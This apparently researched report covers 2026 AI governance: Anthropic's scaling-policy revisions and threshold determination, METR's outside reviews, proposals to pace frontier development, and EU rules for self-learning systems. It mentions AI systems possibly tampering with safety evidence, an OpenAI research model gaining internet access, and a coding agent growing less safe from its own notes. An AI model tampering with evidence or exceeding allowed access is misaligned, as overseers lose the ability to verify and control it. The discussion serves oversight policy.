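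Anthropic's policy also used to include a pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026, partly because it saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors pushed ahead quickly.

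The current policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at the threshold regardless of what its competitors do. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, misconduct by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It also plans to do ambitious security research and test whether its methods for auditing models can be fooled.

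A separate list covers what the whole industry should do. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. The argument should account for the chance that AI systems have tampered with the evidence, since they may by then be doing much of the safety analysis. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally.

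It does promise to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It promises the same when its own safeguards are weaker and it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have a comparable model has contained the risk. Neither promise applies if several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless, which is also when competition gives them all the strongest reason to cut corners on safety.

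GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about these constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise its policy, so the old pledge was never as binding as it seemed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects laboratories to change any threshold they cross without apparent harm. Anthropic has already reworded this threshold twice since February, though it described the first change as a clarification.

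### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out having reached an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so took judgements "more subjective than we would like". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* then found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

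ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction, because models had reached the top of the company's best tests.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which meant describing its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the successive versions of its securities filing:

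| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | AI speeds up progress by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Securities filing | The company might notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has already happened once, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Models from July had plausibly crossed it |
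| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met it, based on expected progress |

Zinner notes that the last two entries are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall pace. The disagreement between Anthropic and METR was smaller than it looks. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. Cotra, who had seen only the public evidence, concluded on 6 November that it had been crossed.

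METR's estimate of the speedup was close to 2 but too uncertain to show clearly whether the speedup had reached the threshold of exactly 2. That uncertainty could justify either acting early or waiting for more data, and the policy doesn't specify which would be the worse error. It does suggest adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences, which would lower the stakes of each decision.

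Waiting for better data also means recognising an acceleration late. If the pace of progress doubles and a company takes six months to recognise it, the company has by then made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. According to the filing, much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Counting expected acceleration avoids this delay, and Anthropic deserves some credit for not waiting until the doubling was beyond dispute.

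But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. As Zinner points out, the filing names no particular models and gives no size or date for the expected speedup. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them because Anthropic had redacted them. A company could partly remedy this by leaving a dated copy of such forecasts with an outside reviewer, who could later report how accurate they were. The public still couldn't judge the company's decision when it was made, but would learn how far to trust its next decision.

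Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A securities filing is an odd place to announce a safety decision, but investors can sue over material misstatements in it, which is an advantage over a voluntary policy.

### What outside reviewers can see

Outside reviews vary a lot in depth. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

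*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it or redact anything, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Still, readers can't know how often a company with a veto would allow a damaging review to be published.

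Anthropic's policy sets a higher standard for risk reports that cover models past the threshold if redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. At least one outside reviewer must see each section with only legally required redactions, and can publish criticism that reveals no confidential information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company chooses them, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its management.

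It is unclear whether November's determination triggers this duty. The policy requires the review when a *model* crosses the threshold, but Anthropic based its determination on future models and its overall pace. On a literal reading, the company could have met its threshold without yet having a model that requires the review. It has said that more reports will follow, so it may commission a review anyway.

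### Ways to slow the loop

Anthropic has also tried to limit how much its models help others to build frontier AI. Willison (2026) quotes the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which described safeguards that would make Claude less effective, without telling users, at tasks such as building systems to pre-train large models. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It withdrew the policy after researchers objected.

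Secrecy was the worst part of the plan. A researcher whose experiment failed could not have known whether the idea was bad or Claude had quietly given poor help. That would have corrupted the feedback that research, including safety research, depends on.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected that the restriction would have increased Anthropic's power, since Anthropic could still use its best model for its own research. He argued that a company that really wants to slow AI progress should bar itself from using the top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He said the frontier would then "by definition" stop advancing, but a competitor could use the model to overtake the leader. His rule would at least slow the leader's own research.

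OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a pause in training and evaluating the company's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August. These pauses show that a leading company can stop frontier training and restart it. They are weaker evidence on whether it would pause because progress was too fast, without an incident to force the decision.

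More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He also wants mandatory outside tests and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause.

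The wait would give a company time to look for faults before a model could pass them on. It would matter more as progress sped up. A 90-day wait is a modest delay if a new generation takes a year, but it becomes the main limit if a generation takes a month, because it allows at most about four generations a year. A company could avoid the rule by taking many small steps, none of which produced a "much stronger" model, so the rule would have to apply to the total gain since the last wait.

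The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it this month, those measures would start in mid-2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

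A limit on growth also requires a way to measure it. In 2026, a regulator tracking OpenAI's pretraining loss would have seen a sharp break that a regulator tracking broad capability indices would have missed. A limit on the computing power used for automated research would be easier to check, but it would do less to slow growth that comes from better algorithms.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would protect the companies that asked for them. The concern is reasonable, because large companies can more easily afford evaluators and legal teams, and a rule that slows everyone keeps the current leaders ahead. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would spare most small developers, but not a new company trying to build one.

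*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a reason to think that Anthropic's position reflects both self-interest and concern for safety. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic will accept evaluators on site, but wants the other limits to apply across the industry.

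Competition between countries is a harder problem. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed models, so a 90-day wait in the leading country could erase its lead. The gap may be larger, since the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. But a lasting limit would probably still need an international agreement and a way to verify it, which is why the employees asked for tools in their letter before they asked for a slowdown.

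### Systems that learn after deployment

Anthropic's threshold nominally covers automated research in robotics, energy and weapons as well as AI. For now, the company tests only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and better suited to current models. That is a reasonable priority, but it leaves out robots that keep learning while they work. A fleet of household robots could learn dangerous behavior without affecting the pace of AI progress.

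The policy also ties its extra risk analyses to newly deployed models, but an agent can change a lot without a new model. Shao and colleagues' coding agent, for example, became less safe just by reading its own notes. A rule that applies only when a company releases a new model would not cover this.

Foster-McBride argues that policymakers should treat systems that learn from experience differently from those that only hold knowledge. He proposes that an agent practise in three tiers of settings, which are toy simulations, realistic simulations and the real world. It would move up gradually, with safety monitors and close supervision during its first real trials. Developers would keep testing it and be ready to restore an earlier version.

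A regulator could base evidence requirements on these tiers, so that a robot had to pass tests in a realistic simulator before it worked near people. But the tiers suit robots better than software agents, which can do real damage without ever running in a physics simulator. The tiers also don't account for what a system can change about itself. A robot that adjusts its grip needs less scrutiny than one that rewrites the rules for accepting its own updates, even if both work in the same kitchen.

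Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

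Suppose a high-risk warehouse robot can adjust its grip between 5 and 40 newtons, and its maker documented and tested that range. The robot can keep learning within the range without a new assessment. If it learns to take a shortcut through an area where people work, and its maker did not plan for this, the robot may need a new assessment.

Listing changes in advance works well for a few settings with known limits. It is much harder for recursive self-improvement, because a provider can't list the changes that a rewritten improvement procedure will later propose. The provider could instead set limits that every change must stay within. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, takes this approach by requiring that machines with self-evolving behaviour stay within their defined task and movement space, and that people can correct them at any time. Safety components that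 use machine learning to evolve also need an outside assessment.

These rules do little about the software loop. AI research is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so an AI that helps build its successor inside a laboratory doesn't need a high-risk assessment for that work, however much it changes.
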